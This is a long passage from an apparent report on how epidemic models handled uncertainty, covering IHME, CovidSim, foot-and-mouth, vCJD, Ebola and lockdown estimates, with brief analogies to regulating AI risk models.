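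A test of a simpler Dutch model gave a similar result. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of leaving lockdown and found that the pressure on intensive care depended above all on how many people followed the measures and how well officials could trace infections. Uncertainty about the virus itself mattered less. The paper also points out that one policy can look better than another on best guesses yet be more likely to overwhelm hospitals, so an official who sees only the best guesses could choose the wrong policy.

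Even with 19 inputs varying at once, CovidSim fitted the recorded UK deaths poorly, and the simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both scenarios. Edeling and colleagues then used British hospital data to set the triggers, starting the measures at about 238 intensive care cases a week and ending them at 46, but the fit was not noticeably better. They concluded that the epidemic must have started earlier than assumed in Report 9. They also suspected the model's structure, which wider ranges for the 19 inputs would not have changed. A large share of British infections spread in hospitals and care homes, which the code did not represent explicitly.

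Edeling and colleagues acknowledge that Imperial's Report 9 compared policies and did not claim to predict deaths over the coming months. The ranges Edeling and colleagues produced also involved judgement. For instance, they held the reproduction number fixed within each scenario, though it was among the least certain numbers in March 2020. Readers therefore need to know which assumptions modellers varied to produce a range and which they held fixed.

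### IHME's bell curve

IHME released its first model on 26 March 2020 to help hospitals plan for beds and ventilators. The model did not represent people infecting each other. IHME's team fitted a curve to reported deaths, which it considered more reliable than case counts because so few people could get tests. *Appendix B* (2020), IHME's technical description, gives a curve for cumulative deaths that implies this formula for each day:

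daily deaths = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

Here t is the day, p is the eventual total, α sets how quickly deaths rise and β is the day of the peak. This is the standard bell curve, which has one peak and then falls toward zero. Because it is symmetric, daily deaths ten days after the peak equal those ten days before it, and the eventual total is always twice the number of deaths up to the peak.

Real epidemics usually decline more slowly than they grow. If the reproduction number starts at 2.4, it has to drop to about 0.42 for infections to fall as fast as they rose. Edeling and colleagues note that the UK's reproduction number had not gone below 0.7. At that level, it takes about two and a half rounds of transmission to undo one round of the early growth.

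Early on, fitting the curve to death counts also left the peak date and total deaths very uncertain. Suppose a state has 100 deaths a day, and the number is growing by about 20% a day. Bell curves that peak in 10 days and in 20 days both fit those facts, but the first gives a total of about 4,800 deaths and the second about 18,500. The two curves differ by less than 5% over the previous three days, so it would be hard to tell from the death counts which one was right.

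IHME had to estimate the date of the peak from places that the virus had hit earlier, using the time between closures and the peak there. At first this meant Wuhan, and later it also included parts of Italy and Spain. IHME also assumed that states without full closures would impose them within seven days. For many states, the projection therefore depended heavily on Wuhan's experience and on a guess about what governors would do.

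The model reached the White House almost at once, and Deborah Birx cited it at a briefing on 29 March (Schroeder 2021, *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*). Two days later, she said that the best models predicted 100,000 to 200,000 American deaths even with strict distancing (Michigan Public 2020). *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths*, in Nautilus, describes how the case for distancing until at least 30 April was put to President Trump.

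By mid-April IHME's estimate had fallen below 70,000, and its projections were shaping White House thinking about reopening, according to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*. The model was badly suited to that decision because it had no scenario in which states reopened.

### The critics and IHME's reply

Jewell and colleagues objected that the projections had "no epidemiologic basis" and assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere. China had imposed tighter restrictions than most countries, and South Korea had tested widely, so using their curves to project America's was optimistic. The model also implied that less than 5% of the population would catch the virus. If more did, deaths could exceed the top of IHME's range, which some people were reading as a worst case.

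The projections were also unstable. IHME's figure for New York rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days. Theo Vos of IHME replied that such changes were well within the stated bounds, and this one was, since the first range ran from 5,167 to 26,444. But the bounds were often wrong even for the next day's deaths, which should be easier to predict. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared these predictions with the true count in each state and found that from 30 March to 2 April the count fell outside the 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states, rather than the expected 5% or so. Many more states fell inside during April, but mainly because IHME had widened the intervals, as its central predictions were no more accurate.

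Schroeder defends IHME's model against the most common complaint, that it projected about 60,000 deaths when the United States passed 100,000 before the end of May. The heading on IHME's website was "projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the country never had full social distancing. On this reading, the figure was a conditional projection close to a best case, and the public missed how grim it was. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, made this defence harder by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast."

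Schroeder's defence holds for the final death toll but not for the next-day predictions. People who die tomorrow mostly caught the virus weeks ago, so a governor's failure to close schools next week cannot explain the error in those predictions. The defence also doesn't justify the symmetric curve, which was an assumption about how deaths would fall even if every state did close.

During April, IHME began adding together 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart, because many real peaks were wider or lopsided (*Appendix B*). The combined curve could have a flat top and a slower decline, but projected deaths still had to fall after the last peak. The team also assumed that states would bring in closures within 21 days instead of seven. With these changes, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) put US deaths through July at 60,308, with a range of 34,063 to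 140,381.

With its second change, IHME conceded the critics' main point. On 4 May, IHME (2020) announced that it had combined the curve with a model of transmission, which could show infections rising again as people moved around more. The new version projected 134,475 deaths through early August, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890. The better structure did not immediately improve the predictions. Marchant and colleagues found that from 2 to 5 May, death counts fell inside the next-day intervals in only 23% to 55% of states, and that the new version mostly predicted too many deaths.

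IHME's announcement attributed the higher total to rising mobility and the easing of restrictions. But IHME had changed its method at the same time, and a commentary in the Timmerman Report complained that IHME's full update acknowledged both possible causes but the headlines did not. IHME could have separated the two effects by also running the new model on the old assumption that distancing would continue.

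### The foot-and-mouth cull

An assumption about how disease spreads between farms had large consequences in Britain in 2001. Foot-and-mouth, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out in February and reached just over 2,000 farms by the end of September. In late March the government set a target of slaughtering the animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours, whether or not the neighbours' animals looked ill. The culls and related slaughter for welfare reasons killed more than six million animals over the epidemic.

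Several modelling groups advised the government, including Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial. Its early model treated each farm as either infected or not, and assumed that the chance of one farm infecting another fell with distance. The team estimated how steeply it fell from investigators' records of each infection's probable source. If most of the risk lies close by, and farms pass on the virus before anyone notices sick animals, then culling only infected farms will always come too late. The case for killing the neighbours' animals follows almost directly from those two assumptions.

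Many vets rejected the models. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) argued that they used poor data and unrealistic assumptions about the disease, and that new cases had peaked before the neighbour cull could have had much effect. Investigators had often recorded "local spread" when they could not identify how the disease had reached a farm, so the records may have overstated the risk of being close to an infected farm. Two farms that share a boundary on a map may also keep their animals far apart, which a visiting vet can see.

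The modellers replied that they had to advise within days, and that groups with differently built models had agreed on the need for speed. Later in 2001, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson published an analysis in *Nature* that used data on all British livestock farms, including the species and number of animals on each. They concluded that the epidemic could not have been controlled as well as it was without culling beyond the infected farms, and that it would have been much smaller if the government had applied the best measures rigorously from the start. But their estimate of what would have happened without the wider cull also came from a model of spread between farms, so they could not fully answer critics who doubted such models.

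Stronger evidence on one of the assumptions came in 2011, when Charleston and colleagues reported in *Science* that infected cattle in their experiments could pass on the virus for only 1.7 days on average, starting about half a day after the first signs of illness. They suggested that pre-emptive culls might be unnecessary if farmers caught cases early and acted fast. This favours the critics, but not decisively, because sheep often show only mild signs, and in March 2001 officials were struggling to slaughter even the visibly infected herds on time.

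### Disclosure and rerunning

IHME disclosed its assumption about distancing in the heading of its website, but readers who thought it unrealistic could not find out how a more realistic one would change the projected death toll. IHME had published its curve-fitting code, but readers could not use it to test this because the early model had no setting for a state that reopened. A written list of assumptions, such as an assumption register, has the same limit if nobody outside the team can change an entry and see the new result.

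Imperial did more to let others reproduce its results, but only after the main decision. Report 9 described its assumptions, but its code was private when the government acted on it. In June 2020, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon (2020), in *CovidSim Report 9*, released the files needed to reproduce the report's main UK tables, with a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person runs the code and compares the results. Edeling and colleagues also reproduced Report 9's results exactly with the original code on one cloud computing service, but their attempt on a Linux machine failed.

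Reproducing a table shows that the published numbers came from the code, but it doesn't test the assumptions, because the same inputs will give the same projected deaths whether or not the assumptions are right. Edeling and colleagues learned more by changing the inputs, which required a supercomputer and help from Imperial's team in choosing which of the 940 inputs to vary. A regulator that asks for code will need people who can run it and developers who will answer their questions.

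Outside scrutiny also takes time. The test of CovidSim appeared eleven months after Report 9, and the first papers on the foot-and-mouth models came out after the neighbour cull had begun. Officials who must decide within days will have only the modellers' own reruns, so they should ask to see the result with each of the two or three most influential assumptions changed.

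## What an uncertainty range covers

Modellers usually publish a range alongside their central figure. This range rarely covers everything they were unsure about, although readers tend to assume that it does. A modeller who gives a 95% interval for next month's deaths is claiming that, if the model is right, about 95% of intervals produced this way will contain the true count. The interval's width reflects only the uncertainties the modeller included in the calculation, normally chance and the values of some inputs. Most intervals leave out errors in the model's structure, behaviour that the model doesn't represent, and the possibility that the scenario won't happen.

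### From a fatality ratio to a death toll

In Report 9's no-response scenario, for example, 81% of Great Britain's 65 million people catch the virus. The estimated fatality ratio is 0.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%.

| Fatality ratio | Calculation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 65 million × 0.81 × 0.004 | about 211,000 |
| 0.9% | 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 | about 474,000 |
| 1.4% | 65 million × 0.81 × 0.014 | about 737,000 |

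These totals only approximate Imperial's simulation, which gave 510,000 deaths at the central ratio. But uncertainty about one input alone makes the highest total 3.5 times the lowest.

The range of 211,000 to 737,000 treats the 81% as certain, although that number is itself the output of a model. It depends partly on the reproduction number, R. In the simplest transmission model, an unchecked epidemic eventually infects a share z of the population, where

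z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Report 9's central value for R is 2.4, which gives a z of 88%. Its lowest value for R, 2.0, gives 80%, and its highest, 2.6, gives 90%. Uncertainty about R therefore adds fairly little to the range in this scenario.

Doubt about the model's structure could widen the range further. The equation assumes that everyone mixes evenly, so new infections start to fall once 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, or 58% if R is 2.4. Many more people catch the virus before the epidemic ends. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (Thompson, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2020) points out that real epidemics reach the most sociable people early. These people would have infected the most others, so their immunity makes infections start to fall sooner. In August 2020 nobody knew how large this effect was for Covid-19. Imperial's simulation represented some uneven mixing, through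 households, schools and workplaces. If it missed so much of the rest that only 60% of people would really have been infected by the end, the central estimate would drop from 474,000 to 351,000.

The range also holds only for the no-response scenario, in which people carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands die.

A close fit to past data does not remove these doubts. In *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020) fitted an S-shaped growth curve to case counts from two Brazilian states. The curve followed the counts closely, but its estimates of the final total and the date of the peak varied widely depending on which day the data ended. An interval based on how far the counts lay from the curve would have been narrow, because such an interval assumes that the epidemic will keep following the curve.

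### Calibration and coverage

One way to check whether a modeller's intervals are too narrow is to collect many of them and calculate the share that contained the outcome, which statisticians call the coverage. A forecaster is well calibrated if their 95% intervals have a coverage of about 95%, their 50% intervals about 50%, and so on. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss about one time in twenty. Even 20 forecasts are a weak test. A forecaster whose 95% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes has about a 7% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 right, assuming the forecasts are independent.

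Coverage alone is also easy to game, because a forecaster can always make the intervals enormous. Evaluators therefore use scores that penalise width as well as misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance between the outcome and the interval, if it misses)

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the score rises by 40 points for each death by which the toll falls outside the interval. Suppose one forecaster gives 450 to 550 deaths and another gives 300 to 700. If 500 people die, the narrow interval scores 100 and the wide one scores 400. If 600 people die, the narrow interval scores 100 + 40 × 50, or 2,100, while the wide one still scores 400. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the range they believe.

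### The Forecast Hub

The largest test of uncertainty intervals in epidemic forecasting comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. Each week, research groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts in a common format, and each forecast gave 23 quantiles of a probability distribution. The Hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble, at first by averaging the models' values at each quantile and from late July 2020 by taking their median.

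*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The 28 included the ensemble and a deliberately naive baseline, whose central forecast was always that next week's deaths would equal last week's. The error column below shows each model's interval score, averaged across many interval levels and divided by the baseline's, with an adjustment for how hard the model's forecasts were to make.

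| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

Excluding the ensemble and the baseline, half of the models had 95% intervals that covered less than 78% of outcomes. The baseline, which contained no epidemiology, had better coverage than all but three of its competitors. Most modellers could predict deaths better than the baseline, but they were too sure of their predictions. The IHME-SEIR model, from the institute whose early bell curve had often failed, had 21% less error than the baseline, yet its 95% intervals missed about two in five outcomes. The epiforecasts model had respectable coverage but more than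 three times the baseline's error.

The ensemble had the lowest error overall and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It was consistently good, but it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. UMass-MechBayes came close to matching it, but officials could not have known in the spring of 2020 that it would. The best performers also changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, and using an ensemble meant officials did not have to guess which model would do well.

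Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, with errors about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that made 20-week forecasts for every state, errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because the models underestimated how far deaths might rise. The baseline, which assumed no change, got worse even faster, so the models were more useful relative to it at four weeks than at one. At one week, 11 models had lower average error than the baseline, and at four weeks 19 did.

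The forecasts did worst at turning points. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. Good average coverage can hide poor coverage during waves. If intervals cover 94% of outcomes in four-fifths of weeks and 75% in the rest, the average is still about 90%, but the weeks with poor coverage may be the ones when a governor has to decide whether to act.

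Scoring models only on turning points would be a mistake. Cramer and colleagues warn that this rewards a forecaster who predicts dramatic change every week and is occasionally right. They also note that deaths may be easier to forecast than cases or hospital admissions, because people die some time after infection. Therefore, the Hub's coverage is probably better than most other epidemic forecasts could achieve.

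### Scoring projections whose conditions failed

A scenario projection may miss because its assumed conditions were wrong, because the model was wrong, or both. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these causes for the 14 rounds of projections the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

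Howerton and colleagues began with the scenarios. Most rounds varied two factors, with a low and a high value for each, such as 70% and 80% of people vaccinated. The scenarios bracketed a factor if its actual value fell between the two. Of the 19 factors the researchers could check, the scenarios bracketed 14. The researchers could not check assumptions about masks and distancing.

Next they selected the weeks in which a comparison with reality was fair. Once a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated made up at least half of US infections, they dropped the remaining weeks of that round, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the weeks that were left, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

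Even in this favourable selection, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered only 79% of outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. They missed about four times as often as they should have. The typical single model's intervals covered only around 40%. Even the closest scenario did not match reality exactly, which may explain some of the remaining misses but seems unlikely to explain them all.

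The 2021 rounds on the Delta variant illustrate structural error. Delta's transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios assumed, but the projections missed the timing and size of its wave and were the Hub's worst. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people had become less cautious during a lull in early summer. A reader who checked only the listed conditions would have trusted the projections. The first Omicron rounds did much better, partly because early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios.

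The ensemble's projections for deaths had 58% less error than projections that assumed no change, but about twice the error of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use newer data. In weeks when the numbers rose, the ensemble's central projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the closest scenarios after seeing what happened, which favours the projections in any comparison with forecasts. If the models were well calibrated, the scenarios nearest to reality should have produced the best projections. In 43% of the comparisons they did not, so some projections were right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning each old model with the conditions that actually occurred would be a better test. AI regulators could ask developers to do the same. If a developer's model assumed 200 attempted attacks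 a year and there were 600, rerunning it with 600 would show whether the rest of the model was accurate.

### Variant CJD

The early projections of variant CJD had some of the widest ranges in epidemic modelling. Nearly 200,000 British cattle fell ill with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in an epidemic that began in 1986. In March 1996 scientists linked BSE to variant CJD, a new and always fatal human brain disease that people had probably caught by eating contaminated beef. Modellers could estimate how many infected cattle people had eaten, but they did not know how easily the disease passed to humans or how long symptoms took to appear, so the few early deaths could have been most of the epidemic or only its beginning.

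*Predictions of the incidence of new variant CreutzfeldtJakob disease* (Dealler, 1998) reviewed predictions that ranged from under 1,000 cases to over a million. In January 2000, Oxford scientists calculated a maximum of 14,000 cases if the rate did not rise over the next year, according to *CJD toll likely to be lower* (FWi, 2000). The number of cases rose instead. That August, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues tried more than five million combinations of inputs and found that the deaths so far were consistent with a total of anywhere from 63 to 136,000 cases. The total could exceed 6,000 only if the average incubation period was about as long as a human life, according to the press release reproduced in *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (HUM-MOLGEN, 2000).

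*Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2003), reported that the upper limit of their 95% interval for future cases fell from about 50,000 with data to the end of 2000 to 7,000 with data to the end of 2001 and 540 with data to the end of 2002. The limit fell because of new data, not a better model. Annual deaths had dropped from 28 to 20 to 17, which was hard to reconcile with a huge epidemic still to come.

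Ghani and colleagues' best estimate was 40 future cases, with an interval of 9 to 540. If they had known that the expected number was 40, chance alone would have given a range of about 28 to 53, so most of the width came from uncertainty about the inputs. Even so, the interval covered only the roughly 40% of people who shared a genetic type with every patient tested so far, and only infections from eating beef. When they also fitted the model to a survey that had found one apparent infection in 8,318 stored appendixes, the upper limit rose to 2,600.

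Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, count 178 British cases in all and none since 2016. About 53 of the cases after 2002 were of the kind that the 2003 model covered, a number well inside its interval and not far from 40. A rival model from 2001 also did well. According to Klarreich, in *BSE's epidemic proportions*, it estimated about 205 cases, with an upper limit of 403, and a critic was surprised that the range was so narrow. The critic may still have been right, since a range can contain the correct answer even when there isn't enough evidence to justify making it so narrow.

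Including more causes did not make the projections more accurate. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) added blood transfusions and the other genetic types, which earlier work had left out. Roberts and colleagues report that its median projection was 390 future cases, with an interval of 84 to 3,000. They now expect about three more cases and put the chance of ten or more at around 5%, so even the bottom of the 2010 interval looks too high. Modellers who add a cause to cover structural uncertainty also have to estimate its inputs, and in this case they had very little data.

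The new estimate also depends on a structural choice, the assumed distribution of incubation times. Replacing it with one that allows more extreme values raises the expected number of future cases from 2.7 to 6.6. If doctors have also missed four past cases in the less susceptible genetic types, the expected number rises to 17.9.

### What a very wide range can tell a government

A health minister could not have used a range of 63 to 136,000 cases to decide how many specialist nurses to train. The minister also could not have taken the middle of the range as a best guess, because the range covered the totals the data allowed but gave no probabilities for them. But the model did show that the incubation period was the unknown that mattered most. A very large epidemic required a very long incubation period, which would also spread the cases out. Spread evenly over 60 years, 136,000 cases would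 be about 2,300 a year. That would be a terrible burden, but it would build up slowly enough for the health service to expand in response.

The modellers could also say what evidence would narrow the range. The Independent reported in 2000 that the upper limit would fall significantly if new cases stayed stable over the next few years. This gave the government a reason to pay for surveillance and tissue surveys, and to put off irreversible commitments until the results came in.

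Some precautions were worth taking at almost any point in the range. Brown, Will and colleagues (2001) wrote in *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* that nobody could yet predict the size of the outbreak, and that many governments were still adding measures to stop the disease spreading through surgery and donated blood. Britain began removing white cells from donated blood in 1999, and all three confirmed cases of the disease from transfusions came from blood given before that change. A model can also estimate the effect of such measures when the size of the outbreak is still very uncertain. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reported in *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD* that public health measures had cut the modelled worst case for transfusions from 900 future deaths to 300.

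The range was less helpful for deciding how long to keep expensive precautions. Roberts and colleagues note that disposable surgical instruments may have made operations such as tonsillectomies more dangerous, and that refusing British plasma reduced the supply of plasma-based treatments. With 136,000 cases still possible, almost any precaution could look justified, so officials also needed a rough estimate of how likely the high totals were.

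### When agreement between models is evidence

Both US hubs got better coverage from an ensemble than from a typical single model, partly because different models' errors tend to cancel out and partly because disagreement between models gives some indication of structural uncertainty. The way modellers combine the ranges determines how much of that disagreement the ensemble's range reflects.

Suppose one model gives a 95% interval of 90 to 110 deaths and another gives 490 to 510. Averaging the ends of the intervals gives 290 to 310, a range that is almost impossible under either model. Giving each model a 50% chance of being right and pooling the probabilities instead produces an interval of about 92 to 508, if both distributions are bell curves. Averaging makes sense if the models are imperfect estimates of the same thing, and pooling if they are competing theories, which is closer to deep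 uncertainty. The Scenario Hub's organisers came to see their models as competing theories, and from the fourth round they used a version of pooling that drops the highest and lowest values. In Howerton and colleagues' tests, this trimmed version performed better than both averaging and ordinary pooling.

No method of combining models can remove an error that they all share. If n models are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

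n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones, and adding more models of the same kind never gets the number above two.

*Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* (Bicher, Zuba and colleagues, 2022) describes a small ensemble of models that forecast cases for Austria's government. Three teams built very different models, one of which simulated every resident of the country, but all three used the same official data. Their forecasts were typically closer to each other than to the later case counts, and in October 2020 all three missed the steep rise that began the second wave. Giving more weight to the models with the best recent record only cut the median error from 5.2% to 5.0%.

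The Austrian teams based their intervals on their own past errors, a sensible way to include structural error without identifying its cause. But this method only captures the kinds of error that have already happened. The intervals widened sharply after the October failure, too late to warn of it. When all the models underestimated cases that August, however, the shared error suggested that something outside them had changed, and contact tracers found a growing number of infections among returning travellers.

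Agreement between models is good evidence that their result does not depend on the assumptions on which they differ. If a simulation of individuals and a simple set of equations both project full hospitals, the projection probably does not depend on the level of detail, but it may still depend on the case counts they both used. The foot-and-mouth modellers of 2001 defended the cull by pointing out that differently built models agreed. If those models all relied on the records of local spread that the vets complained about, their agreement did not answer the complaint.

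AI risk models can share inputs in the same way. Five models might break a cyberattack into different steps but take their success rates from the same panel of experts or the same test of hacking skill. A regulator would learn more from replacing that input in one model, for instance with a second panel, than from adding a sixth model that also used it.

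## Testing and updating a model whose warnings change events

Comparing a prediction with the outcome is a fair test only if the prediction did not affect the outcome. Weather forecasts do not affect the weather, but a frightening projection of deaths from an epidemic can lead a government to close schools and people to stay at home. Suppose modellers project 10,000 deaths if nobody reacts, but people do react and 1,000 die. Perhaps the reaction saved 9,000 lives, or perhaps the disease was milder than the modellers thought and would have killed 1,000 people anyway. The death count alone cannot show which explanation is right.

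A warning is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the harm it describes. When critics count such a warning as a failed forecast, modellers can rightly reply that the response prevented the harm, but they can give the same reply when their model was wrong. An AI developer that delays a release because of a high risk estimate, and then sees no attacks, can claim that the delay worked. Outsiders therefore need to check whether the response was early and strong enough to explain why the predicted harm did not occur.

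### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

By the end of August 2014, West Africa had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola, an often fatal disease that spreads through close contact with the sick and the dead. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 26 September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. Correcting for under-reporting raised the projection to 1.4 million, or about one person in seven. Both figures applied only if nobody stepped up the response and communities did not change their behaviour, for example by making burials safer.

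The model was a spreadsheet that divided patients into three groups: those in treatment units, those at home with precautions that reduced the risk to others, and those at home without effective isolation. Patients in treatment units infected fewer than one other person each on average, so moving more people into the first two groups could end the epidemic. Meltzer and colleagues calculated that about 70% of patients needed to be in those groups.

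Most of the 550,000 projected cases came from compounding. The model gave about 8,000 cases by the end of September, and reaching 550,000 by 20 January requires cases to double about every 18 days. If they double every 30 days instead, the total is about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues checked the model against case counts from up to about two weeks after the data they had fitted, and it was within 9% in both countries. But a test this short can miss an error that matters later. Doubling every 18 days rather than every 21 gives only 8% more cases after two weeks, but more than twice as many by January. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

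To correct for under-reporting, the CDC team compared the model's implied number of hospital beds in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the real number. They multiplied the case totals by the ratio, 2.5. They acknowledged that this factor could change over time and differ between regions. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic*, a later study of Sierra Leone, found that reporting rates did vary widely between districts and rose over time.

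Improved reporting can also make an epidemic seem to grow faster than it does. Suppose reported cases quadruple in 40 days while the share of cases that are reported rises from 40% to 60%. Reported cases have doubled every 20 days, but true cases have doubled only about every 28 days.

*Spatiotemporal Analysis of the 2014 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* gives the official count by 31 May 2015 as 10,666 cases in Liberia and 12,827 in Sierra Leone, a total of 23,493. The projection of 550,000 was about 23 times that total, even though the count includes four extra months. The official count is not corrected for under-reporting, so comparing it with the 1.4 million figure is unfair and makes the gap look more than twice as large.

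### How much of the gap the response explains

In January 2015 the CDC published new estimates and explained the change in *Questions and Answers* (2015). Its September figures had shown what could happen if nobody did anything to slow Ebola. Since then, the response had added treatment units, home care kits and community education, and people had changed their behaviour. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* similarly presumes that treatment units, safe burials and protection kits caused the decline in Liberia.

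The timing makes it hard to give the published warning much credit. Liberia's outbreak peaked in September 2014, according to *Use of Capture–Recapture to Estimate Underreporting of Ebola Virus Disease* (Gignoux, Idowu and colleagues, 2015), and the CDC published its projection on 26 September. The large commitments of foreign aid were also at most a few weeks old. Earlier local efforts and people's own caution could have turned the epidemic by then, but the CDC's projection probably did not.

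Other modellers doubted that the planned measures could do so much. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* forecast no peak before the end of 2014 and concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would reduce cases but not halt the epidemic. The epidemic did end, so either the response was more effective than that model allowed, people changed their behaviour in ways it left out, or it overestimated the epidemic's growth from the start. Overestimated growth is a real possibility. *Projected Treatment Capacity Needs in Sierra Leone* warned that its own model was highly likely to overestimate the outbreak because it ignored differences in how much contact people have. A disease that spreads mainly among families and carers can run out of people to infect in one community without reaching the next.

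One of the CDC's own scenarios provides a rough check. The share of patients in treatment units starts to rise on 23 September and reaches 70% by 22 December, and the epidemic peaks at 1,335 cases a day before any correction for under-reporting. If daily cases double every 20 days up to that peak, there are nearly 40,000 cases before the decline begins, far more than the two countries had reported by the following May. So a prompt response of the size the CDC had modelled does not fully explain why reported cases were so much lower than forecast. Either people changed their behaviour sooner or more than in that scenario, or the model overestimated growth, and probably both.

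The projection was still useful for decisions about aid. Even if cases had doubled every 30 days, the resulting 106,000 Ebola cases would have justified a very large aid effort. Meltzer and colleagues also calculated that each 30-day delay in expanding treatment would roughly triple the peak number of daily cases, which gave governments a reason to hurry. They wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely once the promised help arrived. The 1.4 million figure had much weaker support than this advice because it depended on five months of unchanged growth and a correction factor from a single day.

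### How many deaths lockdowns averted

To estimate how many lives a policy saved, a modeller needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) estimated that government measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million. The team worked backwards from recorded deaths to the infections that caused them weeks earlier, and from infections to the reproduction number, R, which had fallen on average from about 3.8 to 0.66. They then ran the model again with R fixed at its starting value and took the difference between the two death tolls.

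In that second run, people behave as normal while millions die. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so if 1% of infected people die, 3.1 million deaths would mean that more than 80% of the population had caught the virus by early May. Flaxman and colleagues called the run "illustrative only". They expected R to fall somewhat even without government orders, which would make their estimate of deaths averted too high. They also left out the extra deaths that would occur in overwhelmed hospitals, which would make it too low. Their range of 2.8 to 3.5 million deaths averted includes neither effect.

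The model also assumed that government measures caused any fall in R, because it let R change only on dates when a government introduced one. If frightened people began staying at home a few days before a lockdown, the model had to attribute the resulting fall to some official measure. It attributed most of the fall to lockdowns, which it estimated had cut R by 81%. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the other measures, because governments had introduced them so close together.

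Sweden is a useful test because it was the only one of the 11 countries that never locked down, and R fell there too. The model could fit this because it included a separate local effect for the last measure in each country. In Sweden that measure was a ban on public events, which the published model estimates cut R by 71%, compared with less than 2% in the other ten countries. Swedes may be unusual, but it seems more likely that the model tends to attribute the fall in R to whichever measure came last.

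Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, compared this approach with two alternatives, using data from 14 European countries.

| What the model uses to explain changes in R | Estimated effect of lockdown |
|---|---|
| Dates of government measures | The most effective measure in the original 11 countries |
| How much people moved around | Little or none, because R was usually already very low when lockdown began |
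| Both | No consistent effect, though banning public events helped |

The model based only on movement fitted the data best. Imperial had developed that one too, for the United States, so the disagreement was not between rival groups of modellers.

Chin and colleagues showed that the estimated effect of lockdown depended heavily on a modelling choice that the death counts alone could not settle. Their results do not show that lockdowns were useless. If a lockdown works by keeping people at home, a model that includes both movement and lockdowns will attribute much of the benefit to the fall in movement. A good fit to the past is also weak evidence of how well a model can describe a spring without any measures, since no country had one.

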